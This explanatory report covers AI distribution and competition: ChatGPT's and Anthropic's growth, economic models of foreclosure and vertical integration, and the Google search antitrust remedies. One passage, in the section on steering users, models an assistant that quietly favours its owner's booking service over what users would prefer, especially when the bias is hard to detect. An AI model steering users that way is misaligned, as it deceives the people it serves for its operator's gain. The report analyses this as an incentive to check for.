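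Meta will need people to keep using Muse after they sign up, because it plans to keep Muse free for most people and charge businesses a fee when it helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Сизов adds that Zuckerberg expects Muse eventually to bring in more per user than Meta's older apps, but that it will need a lot of computing in the near term.

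### How ChatGPT grew without a platform

OpenAI announced in early August 2026 that ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly users, though outside data suggest it may have done so in June, according to Ramzanali and Thayer. On 29 September, Sam Altman said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Weekly users also count as monthly users, so ChatGPT must have had at least 1.2 billion monthly users by then.

OpenAI managed this because ChatGPT needed little distribution at the start. It was free, worked in any browser, and was better than anything else available to the public. People who heard about it from a friend or the news could try it within a minute. Apple connected ChatGPT to Siri only in December 2024, when ChatGPT already had about 300 million weekly users.

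Its history is therefore good evidence that a new kind of product can succeed without an older platform, but weaker evidence that a newcomer could do the same today. Someone launching a chatbot in 2026 would have to draw people away from ChatGPT and Gemini, which are both free and familiar.

OpenAI also gets some of what it lacks from larger companies. Microsoft said in July that ChatGPT was using Web IQ, a Microsoft service that supplies AI products with information from the web. Google had refused to sell OpenAI its search results, but the refusal did less damage than it might have because Microsoft had its own index and was willing to help.

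### Is ChatGPT's search volume a fifth of Google's?

On 2 November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that its "search-like" queries had reached about a fifth of Google's volume. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, notes that Fry did not specify the Google figure, period or region he used for the comparison. Without those details, it is unclear exactly what the fraction measures.

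Google's March 2025 total of more than 5 trillion searches a year comes to about 13.7 billion a day, and a fifth of that is 2.7 billion. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so reaching 2.7 billion a day would take an average of 16 search-like questions per user per week, which is possible. But Google's queries have grown since March 2025. If they have risen by 15%, 2.7 billion a day would be about 17% of Google's volume.

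The definition matters at least as much. Fry counts anything that people would once have used a traditional search engine for, so OpenAI has to guess what each user would otherwise have done. A request for a pancake recipe clearly counts, but a request to adapt the recipe for six people and no eggs might not. Counting how often ChatGPT searches the web wouldn't solve this, because it often searches without being asked. Other estimates collected by Ehsan vary widely.

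| Source | What it compares with Google's searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Questions people would once have taken to a search engine | About 20% |
| Ahrefs, raw ratio | All 2.5 billion daily prompts in July 2025, including coding and writing | 18% |
| Ahrefs, February 2026 | Traditional search queries | About 12% |
| seoClarity | ChatGPT's search volume | 7.5% |

Ahrefs and seoClarity sell tools that help websites appear in search results. Their lower estimates don't disprove Fry's claim, since ChatGPT has grown quickly. If Ahrefs's two figures are comparable, about two thirds of prompts are search-like. At that share, 2.7 billion search-like queries a day would require about 4.1 billion daily prompts, 65% more than in July 2025. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew about 70% from some 700 million over roughly the same period. So the claim is plausible if OpenAI was using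 Google's old total, but probably somewhat high when measured against Google's current one.

Even if it is right, most of these questions may not have replaced Google searches. Google reported its fastest query growth in five years over the same period. People may ask ChatGPT things they would never have typed into a search engine, or ask both and compare the answers. Google's share of about 90% of searches, which Stan reported in June, doesn't show whether ChatGPT is taking searches from Google, because it probably covers only search engines.

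### OpenAI's own distribution

OpenAI has begun to build the kind of distribution Google already has. In October 2025 it launched a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which lets it receive questions typed into the address bar. In May 2025 it agreed to buy io, a hardware start-up co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. A device of its own would let OpenAI reach people without going through Apple's or Google's phones. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside software that programmers already use. The size of the io deal suggests that OpenAI doesn't think a good chatbot is enough to keep its users.

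OpenAI's browser and device have the same problem Bing had. Most people are already happy with their browser and phone, so OpenAI has to persuade them to replace them, whereas ChatGPT was a new kind of product that people could add to what they already used.

Advertising helps pay for free users. Fry said that OpenAI's ad business passed an annual rate of $1 billion within 200 days. Google's Search revenue was running at about $253 billion a year in the third quarter. If ChatGPT does handle a fifth as many searches as Google, it earns about 2% as much advertising revenue per search. The gap should narrow because OpenAI's ads are new, and OpenAI also sells subscriptions.

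### Anthropic sells through its rivals

Anthropic had no platform and no chatbot as popular as ChatGPT, yet its revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of Google Cloud's $30.7 billion. Most of its success has come from businesses, especially programmers who use Claude Code.

Epoch AI found that Claude's share of American users was also rising in its surveys. The trend was barely statistically significant by the usual test, but would not have been under a stricter test that corrected for the ten services Epoch AI checked.

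At list price, 30 million Copilot seats would bring Microsoft $10.8 billion a year, or about $6.5 billion with a 40% discount on every seat. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year. The products differ, since a programmer's agent can use far more tokens than an office assistant, but Microsoft's huge customer base did not guarantee it the larger AI business.

Microsoft had a strong position in coding too. It owns GitHub, where many programmers store and share their code. GitHub had 225 million users in July, and its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, had 50 million. But GitHub lets other companies' coding agents work on its site, so a programmer can start using Claude Code without leaving GitHub. Developers compare these tools closely and can switch easily, so owning GitHub does little to keep them on Copilot.

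Anthropic gets much of its distribution through platforms owned by other companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Claude to their existing cloud customers, and Microsoft also uses it in some of its own products. In January, Microsoft said that more than 1,500 customers had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Foundry, its service for building AI applications. By July, the number of customers building with models from more than one developer had grown fivefold since the start of the year. Anthropic's growth is therefore evidence that a developer doesn't need to own a platform, but not that Anthropic could have grown as fast without access to one.

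A company that rents distribution can lose it if the platform's owner switches to another model. Microsoft says one of its own models matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel at a much lower cost. When Copilot picks the model automatically, Microsoft can give these tasks to its own model without most users noticing. Anthropic is safer where customers ask for Claude by name, as users of Claude Code do.

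Besanson points out that Anthropic also supplies some of its own competitors. Some companies build coding tools on Claude that compete with Claude Code, so they depend on Anthropic much as Anthropic depends on cloud providers.

### When reach helped

Reach seems to have helped most when the model was competitive, the product took over a task people already did in the same place, and it was easy to start using. AI Overviews and Gemini's replacement of the voice assistant on Android phones met all three conditions. Each of the other cases failed at least one.

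| Product | Competitive model | Task people already did there | Effort to start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Good enough for many questions | Searching | None | More than 2 billion monthly users |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes | Writing, email and spreadsheets | An employer has to buy it | Over 30 million of 450 million seats |
| Copilot in Windows | Yes | Few people asked Windows questions | Very little | 1.1% of web visits to AI assistants |
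| Muse | Unclear | No, for email and most shopping | A new app and connected accounts | About 2.5 million daily users |

Google's history is the best evidence that model quality matters. It had Android, Chrome and Search throughout, but its chatbot had a small share of the market until the answers improved. Comparing Google at two dates avoids many of the differences that complicate a comparison with Microsoft, although Google also added new placements over the same period.

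Four or five companies are too few to establish a rule like this. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, so even five companies that all differed would leave three combinations untested. The results are also hard to compare, because paid seats, website visits and daily users can't be put on one scale and each company chooses which of its numbers to publish. Other conditions, such as being free or being early, could fit these cases just as well.

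OpenAI and Anthropic are a biased sample of AI developers without a platform, because they are the ones that succeeded. Inflection AI raised more than $1 billion and launched a chatbot called Pi, but in March 2024 two of its founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft. If ten developers started without a platform and two did well, looking only at those two would make a platform seem unnecessary, even if most of the other eight failed because they lacked one.

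Siri AI is a fairer test because its result isn't known yet. It runs on a competitive model, iPhone owners already talk to Siri, and the new version arrives with an ordinary software update. If the three conditions are right, a large share of iPhone owners should be using it regularly by late 2027, and fewer of them should be opening ChatGPT for everyday questions.

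## Economic theory: when integration shuts out rivals and when it helps users

Google competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for users while renting computing power to both. In economic theory, a company that owns something its rivals need may charge users less than separate companies would, but it may also profit from making its rivals' products worse. Which effect is larger depends partly on how easily rivals can buy what they need elsewhere.

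### A margin on a margin

Suppose one company supplies an AI model and another sells a writing assistant built on it, and neither has competitors. At a price of *P* dollars a month, (100 − *P*) thousand people subscribe. Each subscriber uses $20 of computing, and the assistant's maker has no other costs.

A company that owned both the model and the assistant would earn (*P* − 20) × (100 − *P*) thousand dollars a month, which is highest when *P* is $60. Separate companies each add a margin. If the supplier charges *w* dollars per subscriber, the assistant's maker earns most by setting a price halfway between *w* and $100. Given that response, the supplier earns most by charging the maker $60, so subscribers pay $80.

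| | One company | Two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Price to subscribers | $60 | $80 |
| Subscribers | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Combined profit per month | $1.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Value to subscribers above what they pay | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |

Double marginalisation occurs when two companies in a supply chain each raise their price without counting the sales that the other loses. A single owner would count those losses, so both the companies and their customers would be better off.

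Kwoka and Slade (2020), in *Second Thoughts on Double Marginalization*, accept the theory but argue that regulators apply it too readily. One reason is that companies can often get the same result through a contract instead of a merger. If the supplier charged $20 per subscriber plus a flat $1 million a month, the assistant's maker would set its price at $60 and keep $600,000. Each company would earn $200,000 more than before.

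The gain from merging is also smaller when the buyer has alternatives. A developer that can send easy requests to a cheaper model avoids part of the supplier's margin, and if several suppliers offer equally good models, competition has already removed most of that margin.

Prices can rise when the merged company also sells other brands. Kwoka and Slade give the example of a Coca-Cola bottler that also bottles Dr Pepper. If Coca-Cola owns the bottler, it can gain by making Dr Pepper more expensive, because some customers will switch to Coke. Google Cloud similarly sells Claude alongside Google's own Gemini, but it has little room to raise Claude's price because customers can buy Claude elsewhere.

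Google's clearest saving of this kind is on chips, where it avoids Nvidia's margin. Kwoka and Slade point out that removing a margin does not alone save any resources. Users benefit only if the lower cost leads the company to produce more or charge less. AI Overviews are free, so Google would have to pass the saving on through better or more frequent answers.

### Taking the monopoly profit once

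In the 1970s Richard Posner, Robert Bork and others in the Chicago School argued that a monopolist gains nothing from foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by denying them something they need or giving them a worse version of it.

Suppose many companies sell identical writing assistants, all built on one supplier's model. The supplier charges them $60 per subscriber, and competition keeps their price at $60, so the supplier already earns the full $1.6 million. It would earn no more by launching its own assistant and cutting the others off. If one of these companies made an assistant worth $5 more to every subscriber, the supplier could charge that company $5 more per subscriber and earn another $200,000 a month. By this argument, a monopolist should welcome good products that depend on its own.

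The scientific background to Jean Tirole's 2014 Nobel Prize describes a flaw that he and Oliver Hart found in 1990. The supplier can collect the full profit only if its customers trust it not to undercut them in a secret deal with someone else.

Suppose the supplier sells each of two assistant makers enough computing for 20,000 subscribers, at $60 per subscriber. It could then secretly sell one of them enough for 30,000 instead. With 50,000 subscriptions on the market, the price would fall to $50. The supplier and the favoured company would together earn $900,000 on the larger deal, up from $800,000 on the smaller one. The other company would lose $200,000, because it paid $60 per subscriber and could charge only $50.

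Both makers can foresee this, so neither will pay $60. They end up with about 27,000 subscribers each at a price of about $47, and the supplier can earn at most $1.42 million. If it serves only its own assistant instead, the price goes back to $60 and it earns $1.6 million, so the supplier gains from shutting out rivals while subscribers pay more. AI suppliers also negotiate private discounts with large customers, so a similar problem could arise in their market.

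*A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2007) also discusses theories in which a monopolist bundles its products to exclude rivals and protect its existing business. This motive fits Google better than the secret-deal problem does. The Chicago argument works for products that increase demand for the monopolist's own product, but a chatbot can replace a Google search. To protect its search revenue, Google has reason to keep people from getting used to ChatGPT even if it makes no money on Gemini.

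Theory therefore gives no general answer. *Double Markups, Information, and Vertical Mergers* concludes that vertical mergers are neither good nor bad in themselves, and includes an example in which companies tend to merge even when doing so harms society. Lafontaine and Slade (2021) found too little evidence to support a presumption about purely vertical effects.

### When a supplier gives its rivals worse service

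A supplier can weaken a rival without cutting it off by answering the rival's requests more slowly, limiting how many it accepts, or holding back features. In April 2026 Besanson modelled this choice for a company that sells inference to app developers and also has its own app, as Google does.

Suppose the supplier earns $10 a month on each user of its own app and collects $100,000 a month in fees from a rival. If slowing the rival's service would move 5,000 of the rival's users to the supplier's app, the supplier would gain $50,000 a month. But the rival might switch to another supplier. If the slowdown raises the chance of that by 30 percentage points, the supplier loses an average of $30,000 a month in fees, so the slowdown is still profitable. If it raises the chance by 60 points, the average loss is $60,000, and the supplier would earn more by not slowing the service.

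In Besanson's model, the supplier gives its own app better service than its rivals get when

α·*m*·*s*<sub>U</sub>[(1 − *s*<sub>U</sub>) + *s*] > *pρη*/*q*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value used for Google |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an app's quality that comes from inference, with the rest coming from the developer's own work | 0.80 |
| *m* | Supplier's profit margin on its own app | 0.40 |
| *s*<sub>U</sub> | Share of users who choose the supplier's app | Not given |
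| *s* | Share of users who choose each rival app | Not given |
| *p* | Fee that a rival pays for access | 0.15 |
| *ρ* | Probability that a rival buys access | 0.5 |
| *η* | Percentage change in *ρ* when service changes by 1% | 0.5 |
| *q* | Quality of service a rival gets, from 0 to 1 | Not given |

The left side is the supplier's profit from the users it wins over, and the right side is the fees it loses when rivals leave. The first part of the left side, α*m s*<sub>U</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>U</sub>), is what the supplier gains by slightly improving its own app's service. The second part, α*m s*<sub>U</sub>*s*, is what it gains by slightly worsening a rival's. A gap in service does not prove sabotage, because it may come partly from the supplier's investment in its own product.

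A higher margin on the supplier's own app strengthens its incentive to discriminate against rivals. Higher access fees and rivals that leave easily weaken that incentive. A rule that forced Google to sell access cheaply could therefore lead it to discriminate more, unless someone also checked the quality of that access.

### Checking the estimate for Google

Besanson reports a service gap of 0.27 for Google, the largest among the companies he compares. OpenAI's is 0.20, and Anthropic's is about 0.02 for consumer products. These numbers are outputs of the model, not measurements. Besanson says public data contained no systematic measurements of the gap in April 2026.

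Google's number also doesn't seem to follow from the formula. The gap equals the left side minus the right side, divided by γ, which describes how quickly the cost of better service rises. Besanson sets γ to 1, so the division changes nothing, and his appendices add no other scaling.

For Google, α × *m* is 0.32. The market-share term is at most 0.5, reached with one rival and users split equally between the two apps, so the left side is at most 0.16. Besanson assumes 20 rivals, which lowers that maximum to about 0.084. The right side is at least 0.0375, so the gap is at most about 0.05.

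The problem gets worse when the whole model is solved, with the supplier choosing both levels of service to maximise its profit, as the model assumes. Whatever the market shares, the supplier's own app then gets a service level of at most 0.08 and its rivals get about 0.16 or more, so with these values Google would serve its rivals better than its own app.

A mismatch in units may be the cause. Besanson bases the margin of 0.40 on Google's financial accounts, but the model's formula for the margin, 1/(1 − *s*<sub>U</sub>), never gives less than 1. Using that formula and leaving the other values unchanged gives a gap of roughly 0.27 for a supplier whose app has about 57% of users. The mechanism may therefore be sound, even though the published calibration can't be used to infer how Google treats its customers.

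The same caution applies to Besanson's estimate that discrimination by Google costs society about $45 billion a year. It relies on an assumed loss of about $12 per user.

The model also includes only one supplier, which matches the situation of a developer that has built its product closely around one AI model. Besanson accepts that the incentive is weaker where developers can easily move requests between suppliers, as many of Google's business customers can.

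### Steering users and trapping developers

Besanson extends the model to an assistant that chooses services for its users. Suppose someone asks Gemini to book a hotel, and Gemini can use either Google's booking service or an outside one. Google earns its full margin if Gemini picks Google's service but only a fee if it picks the outside one. In the model, the assistant's bias towards the company's own service grows when that margin is larger, users are less attentive and the bias is harder to detect.

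Agents could make all three larger. A page of search results shows the alternatives, but someone who asks an agent to book a room may see only the confirmation. In the Bing experiment, about a third of people never reconsidered their default search engine, and they would probably pay no more attention to an agent's choice of booking service.

Another extension describes a supplier that is "open early, closed late". At first it gives outside developers the same service as its own app, so they build products on its model. Once switching suppliers has become expensive, it worsens their service until they are barely willing to stay. If a developer could earn $900,000 a year with another supplier but would have to spend $300,000 to switch, the current supplier can worsen its service until the developer earns only $600,000. Developers who expect this may never build the product.

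This strategy is hard to tell from an ordinary shortage. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson treats the episode as something to investigate, because limited capacity or a change in the work customers sent could have looked the same from outside. Google's customers would have the same difficulty, since Google was also short of computing in 2026.

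A supplier can also keep its best AI model from most customers. In Besanson's economic model, the supplier gains more from this when the restricted AI model is much better than the public one and when it excludes more customers. But restrictions can also prevent misuse. Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity partners for only about two weeks, so any advantage those partners had over other customers was brief.

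### What a single owner gains and gives up

Besanson's model is about harm to rivals, but integration can also change how much work goes into a product. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) studies a developer that supplies an AI model and a second company that adapts it for users. Adapting includes writing instructions, connecting the model to data and testing the results. A rival developer enters in the second of two periods.

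The company that adapts the model pays a licence fee for each unit of use, so it keeps only part of the revenue from a better product and does less work on the product than it would without the fee. If it merges with the developer, the fee disappears and it does more of that work. But in the paper's main version, the merged company has to keep using its own model after the rival arrives, even if the rival's model would be cheaper to adapt.

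Experience determines which effect is larger. A company that has used a model for a long time knows the model's weaknesses and can adapt it more cheaply, so the company loses less by staying with it. The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its numerical examples, assuming experience doesn't help.

| | Separate companies | Merged company |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the product, first period | 3.1 | 6.3 |
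| Quality of the product, second period | 14.1, after switching to the rival's model | 6.3 |

Quality doubles in the first period, but users lose more in the second. With these values, users gain overall only if experience cuts the cost of further adaptation by about half. Xu and colleagues assume that the models are equally capable before anyone adapts them. If the rival's model were better, users would lose more by being unable to use it.

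Google ties some of its products to Gemini more tightly than others. AI Overviews and AI Mode run on Gemini, so their users could not get answers from a rival's model when Google fell behind in mid-2026, while companies using Google Cloud could choose Claude. Xu and colleagues also find that society is better off when a merged company can use the rival's model for some of its work than under a complete tie.

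### Why competing platforms choose the same model

Platforms may all end up with the same model even if none of them shuts out its rivals. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a market in which each platform picks one model from a common pool, and each user goes to the platform whose model suits them best. Platforms with the same model split its users equally.

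One example has two platforms and two equally large groups of users. Each model has a score for how well it serves each group.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Group B | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Model 2 is better on average, but one platform chooses Model 1 because it can win all of Group A. Its payoff is half of 0.90, or 0.45. If it switched to Model 2, it would share both groups with the other platform, and its payoff would fall to about 0.41. The platforms therefore offer different models, and the average user gets a score of 0.85.

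In Wei and colleagues' example, adding a third model lowers that average to 0.84. A model that scored 0.91 with Group A and 0.77 with Group B would have this effect. Group A would switch to it from Model 1. The platform with Model 2 would then earn 0.40 from Group B, but it could earn 0.42 by adopting the new model too and sharing both groups. If it did, no platform would offer Model 2, which Group B liked best.

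Platforms are also likely to choose the same model when most users want the same thing. Suppose one model leads by at least 10 points in the largest group of users, and models differ by at most 10 points in other groups. Wei and colleagues' formula implies that all platforms can settle on that model if the largest group contains at least two thirds of users. If models differed by at most 5 points in the other groups, half of users would be enough.

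Apple's choice of Gemini for Siri could be an example of this. Most people ask a voice assistant for similar things, so the same model may suit both Apple and Google. The deal reduces variety, but that alone isn't evidence that Google shut anyone out.

The theory leaves out much of what matters in Google's case. In the theory, users always find the best platform, so defaults have no effect, and platforms don't consider what a model costs. Wei and colleagues' only test on real data used small image generators, so it is uncertain how well the theory describes chatbots.

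### Does more use lead to better AI?

Google's reach could also shut rivals out indirectly if more users gave it more data, the data improved its products, and the better products attracted more users. For this to happen, the data has to be hard to get elsewhere and has to improve quality enough for users to notice and respond.

A weak feedback loop adds to a lead without making it permanent. If 10% more users improve a product by 1%, and a 1% improvement attracts 2% more users, the first 10% leads to another 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total gain of 12.5%. The gain grows without limit only if each round brings in at least as many users as the one before.

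In search, the value of extra data depends on how common the query is. Suppose 30% of people who search for something prefer a particular page, and a search engine estimates that share from their clicks. The table shows the typical error in that estimate, in percentage points, calculated with the standard statistical formula.

| | Smaller search engine | Search engine with ten times as many users |
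|---|---|---|
| Common query | 10,000 clicks, error of 0.5 points | 100,000 clicks, error of 0.1 points |
| Rare query | 5 clicks, error of 20 points | 50 clicks, error of 6 points |

The smaller engine already has enough data for common queries, so Google's scale helps most with rare ones. This is consistent with OpenAI's difficulty in building its own search technology. But the Bing experiment suggests, with an imprecise estimate, that users respond weakly to search quality. Better results might therefore attract few additional users, whether to a rival or to Google.

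A chatbot gets less information from each user than a search engine does. A click on a search result shows which page someone chose, but a chatbot user who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up. Some users do say what was wrong with an answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares answers that AI models revised with and without such feedback. The answers revised with feedback fixed the user's problem more often, but an AI judge usually preferred those revised without it.

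User feedback therefore contains information that AI models can't work out for themselves, but a developer that relies on AI judges to select training data may discard it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study conducted with eBay, describes feedback as a cheap way to improve models but says that a lack of standards also limits its use.

The model rankings offer little evidence that a large audience is decisive, since Anthropic led several of them with far fewer consumers than OpenAI or Google. User data may still help with tasks that few people outside a company can observe, such as purchases that an agent fails to complete.

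Xu and colleagues describe another kind of feedback, in which the customer learns instead of the model. A company's experience with Gemini makes it less likely to leave Google but doesn't improve Gemini for anyone else. A rival can still win new customers, because they have no experience with Gemini to give up.

### Telling exclusion from efficiency

Many facts could mean either that integration shuts out rivals or that it helps users. For example, Google's profits would rise if it made AI more cheaply, but also if it weakened its competitors. More specific evidence could distinguish between the two explanations.

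| What to check | Evidence of exclusion | Evidence of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's speed for outside apps | Slower for Google's rivals than for banks or shops that pay the same price | The same for everyone who pays the same price |
| Service once chips are plentiful | Rivals still wait longer or get fewer features | Waiting times fall for all customers |
| Savings from Google's own chips | Profits rise, but prices and answers stay the same | Prices fall or answers improve |
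| Services that Google's agents choose | Google's own, even when users prefer another in a blind test | Usually the one that users prefer |

Besanson suggests measuring service by sending identical requests through a company's own app and its API at the same time of day, and repeating this for months. The comparison would need care because an app may search the web, add hidden instructions or reuse a stored answer, all of which change its speed. Comparing two outside customers avoids many of these problems because both use the API. If a rival chatbot consistently got slower answers than a bank with the same contract, a general shortage would not explain it.

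The theory helps explain why Google supplies chips to one of its two main rivals, Anthropic, but refused to sell its search results to the other, OpenAI. Anthropic could buy computing elsewhere, but few companies have a search index comparable to Google's. Better search results would also have helped ChatGPT compete for the queries that earn Google the most.

That refusal is the closest of these examples to foreclosure, but it has an innocent explanation. Google spent decades building its index and would have less reason to keep improving it if rivals could use the results to catch up. The harm to OpenAI was limited because it could turn to Microsoft. If Microsoft stopped supplying OpenAI, or if Microsoft's index proved much worse for the questions people ask ChatGPT, Google's refusal would do far more damage to competition.

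## Antitrust cases and regulation

Google refused to sell its search results to OpenAI, but an American judge, Amit Mehta, has since ordered it to sell them to rivals that qualify. The order comes from a case that the Justice Department and a group of states brought in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, over how Google maintained its dominance in search. Generative AI had become one of the main subjects of the case by the time Mehta chose remedies.

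### How Google broke the law

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. American law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product, but Google protected its position with contracts that made it the exclusive default on other companies' browsers and phones. Google paid more than $26 billion for search traffic in 2021. Phone makers that wanted Google Play also had to install Google Search and Chrome.

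In his remedies opinion in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) wrote that about half of American searches went through the defaults these contracts covered. Another 20% came through copies of Chrome that people downloaded themselves, leaving rivals about 30% to compete for. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020.

The contracts also kept data from rivals. A study of 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing in one week found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

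Mehta thought Google's dominance had causes besides the contracts. He wrote that Google had the best search engine and that Microsoft had missed the shift to phones. This affected the remedies, because he applied a rule that a more drastic remedy needs stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly.

### What Google may and may not do

Mehta announced his main decisions in September 2025 and issued them as binding rules on 5 December. The *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) runs for six years, starting 60 days after that date.

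| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Exclusive deals | Google may not pay phone makers or carriers, or license apps to them, on condition that they refuse rival search engines, browsers or AI products |
| Tied deals | Google may not require a company to take Search, Chrome, Assistant or Gemini in order to get Google Play, or make payment for one of them depend on placing another |
| Length of deals | Any contract that pays for placement must end within a year |
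| Default payments | Google may keep paying to be the default or to have its apps pre-installed |
| Chrome and Android | Google keeps both and does not have to show users a choice of search engines |
| Data | Google must give qualified competitors some of its search data at marginal cost |
| Search results and ads | Google must sell both to qualified competitors under five-year licences |

The contract rules cover Gemini as well as Search. Samsung, for example, could accept Google's payment for the search default, sell the assistant placement on its phones to OpenAI, and reconsider both deals a year later. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) described yearly renegotiation as a chance for rivals, particularly AI developers, to compete for these placements.

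The two sides disagreed about which AI products the rules should cover. The plaintiffs wanted to include anything that used generative AI, which Google (2025) called "vastly overbroad". Google's own definitions might have covered little beyond the Gemini and Assistant apps. Mehta's compromise, set out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), covers products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. That includes the Gemini app but not the AI features in Google Photos or Gmail. May (2025) reports in *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google* that Mehta refused the "relaxed injunctive relief" Google had wanted for AI products.

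The judgment restricts Google's deals with other companies much more than its use of its own products. Mehta rejected a ban on Google favouring its own services (self-preferencing), so it can still put Gemini in Chrome's address bar or send people from an AI Overview into AI Mode, which are among its strongest placements.

### Which rivals get the data

To become a "qualified competitor", a company must meet data-security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to American national security. That last condition could exclude Chinese developers. The company must also show that it plans to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for search or search advertising. The words "or with" allow chatbot developers to qualify, since their products compete with search engines but are not search engines.

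Companies have to requalify every year. Google asked for this rule because it feared a company might get the data and then drop its plans to compete. The plaintiffs called it unnecessary bureaucracy. Judge Mehta sided with Google but wrote that Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI would have no trouble renewing.

Qualified competitors get one snapshot of information about Google's index. For each page, it lists the web address, when Google first found and last visited the page, a spam score and a few technical labels. It leaves out the text of the pages, so competitors still have to copy and process the pages themselves.

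Google must also share with rivals, at least twice, the user data used to build two of its search systems, but not the systems themselves. Glue is a detailed log of what people searched for and what they did with the results. RankEmbed is an AI model that finds relevant pages even when they don't contain the words in the query.

Protecting users' privacy may make this data less useful. For example, if Google removed every query that fewer than 50 people had typed, it would hide many personal searches but also the rare queries that rivals most need help with. The plaintiffs and a five-member technical committee choose the safeguards.

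Judge Mehta did not order Google to share the data it uses to train Gemini. He found little evidence that clicks and queries played much part in that training. Google had considered using them in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, but decided that the benefit didn't justify it. Its click and query data therefore seems to be a large advantage for AI answers in Search and a much smaller one for Gemini's underlying models.

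### Buying Google's search results

Building a search index takes years, so the judgment lets rivals buy finished results from Google in the meantime. Google has to deliver these results as quickly and reliably as it does to its existing customers, which addresses the risk that a supplier will quietly give its competitors worse service.

In the first year, a rival can use Google's results for up to 40% of its American queries. The limit then falls over five years, at a pace the court has yet to set. Witnesses told Mehta that a new search company could learn to answer about 80% of queries fairly soon but would find the last 20% very hard. Such a company would start well within the limit. But if the limit fell by eight points a year, it would be 16% in the fourth year, and the company would have to answer at least 84% of queries without Google.

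Chatbot developers may face a more immediate problem, because the judgment covers only queries from human users in the United States and excludes "synthetic queries", a term it doesn't define. On a strict reading, if a chatbot split a user's question into ten searches, Google would have to answer the original question but not the ten searches. That would make the results much less useful to OpenAI than to DuckDuckGo.

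### How AI changed the remedies

No witness at the 2023 trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Judge Mehta treated AI as a reason to make the remedies broader in some ways and milder in others.

AI made Judge Mehta's remedies in the Google search case both broader and milder. He broadened them to stop Google from using the kind of contracts it had used for search to win the market for chatbots. He also saw chatbots as the most promising challengers to Google Search, so the remedies let their developers get its data. The remedies became milder because AI developers had plenty of money, and Mehta hoped they could outbid Google for defaults. During the first trial, investors had regarded competing with Google in search as hopeless, but by 2025 they were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies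 that might do so.

The evidence that chatbots were already hurting Google was mixed. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari, the iPhone's browser, had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Mehta found that Google's American queries had risen by 1.5% to 2% since AI Overviews arrived. That is consistent with the 10% increase Google claims for the kinds of queries that show an AI Overview. If those were 18% of all queries, as in Pew's sample, the total would rise by 1.8%.

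Mehta's description of the chatbot market quickly became outdated. Google estimated that in March 2025 the Gemini app received 140 million queries a day and ChatGPT 1.2 billion. Gemini has since grown to a billion monthly users, and critics of the ruling say this growth shows that the remedies were too weak. Mehta was right, though, that AI developers could raise money. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by mid-2026.

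The judge refused to make Google sell Chrome because he did not think the illegal contracts had contributed enough to Google's dominance to justify a sale. Google had not used Chrome to impose those contracts. He also expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky", since Chrome relies on Google's systems for security, updates and sign-in. The plaintiffs have not appealed this decision, so a sale of Chrome is no longer at issue in the case.

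### Should Google be able to pay for defaults?

The plaintiffs also asked Mehta to ban nearly all payments for search defaults, and his refusal is now their main complaint about the remedies. A simplified auction helps explain the disagreement.

Suppose searches on one company's phones earn Google $100 million a year in advertising when Google is the default. If a rival becomes the default, half of the searches go back to Google, which is close to what happened in the Bing experiment. The rival earns 60 cents from a search that would earn Google a dollar, so the default is worth $30 million to the rival and $50 million to Google, which would lose that much without it. Google can outbid the rival by paying slightly more than $30 million, even if the contract lasts only a year and isn't exclusive.

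The weakness in Mehta's remedies is that Google can still outbid rivals for the default, even though phone makers are free to sell it to someone else. Mehta admitted that continued payments could make the other remedies less effective.

A ban has problems too. The phone maker could accept the rival's money, but with Google out of the bidding, the rival would have no reason to offer anything near $30 million. Or the phone maker could avoid annoying its customers by keeping Google as the default for no payment. Google would then keep the same searches and save $30 million. Cue told the court that Apple had to choose what was best for its customers and that this was still Google.

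Mehta feared that losing the payments would hurt small browser developers and lead to more expensive phones and less innovation. He decided this risk was enough to reject a payment ban for now, but said he would reconsider if competition did not recover.

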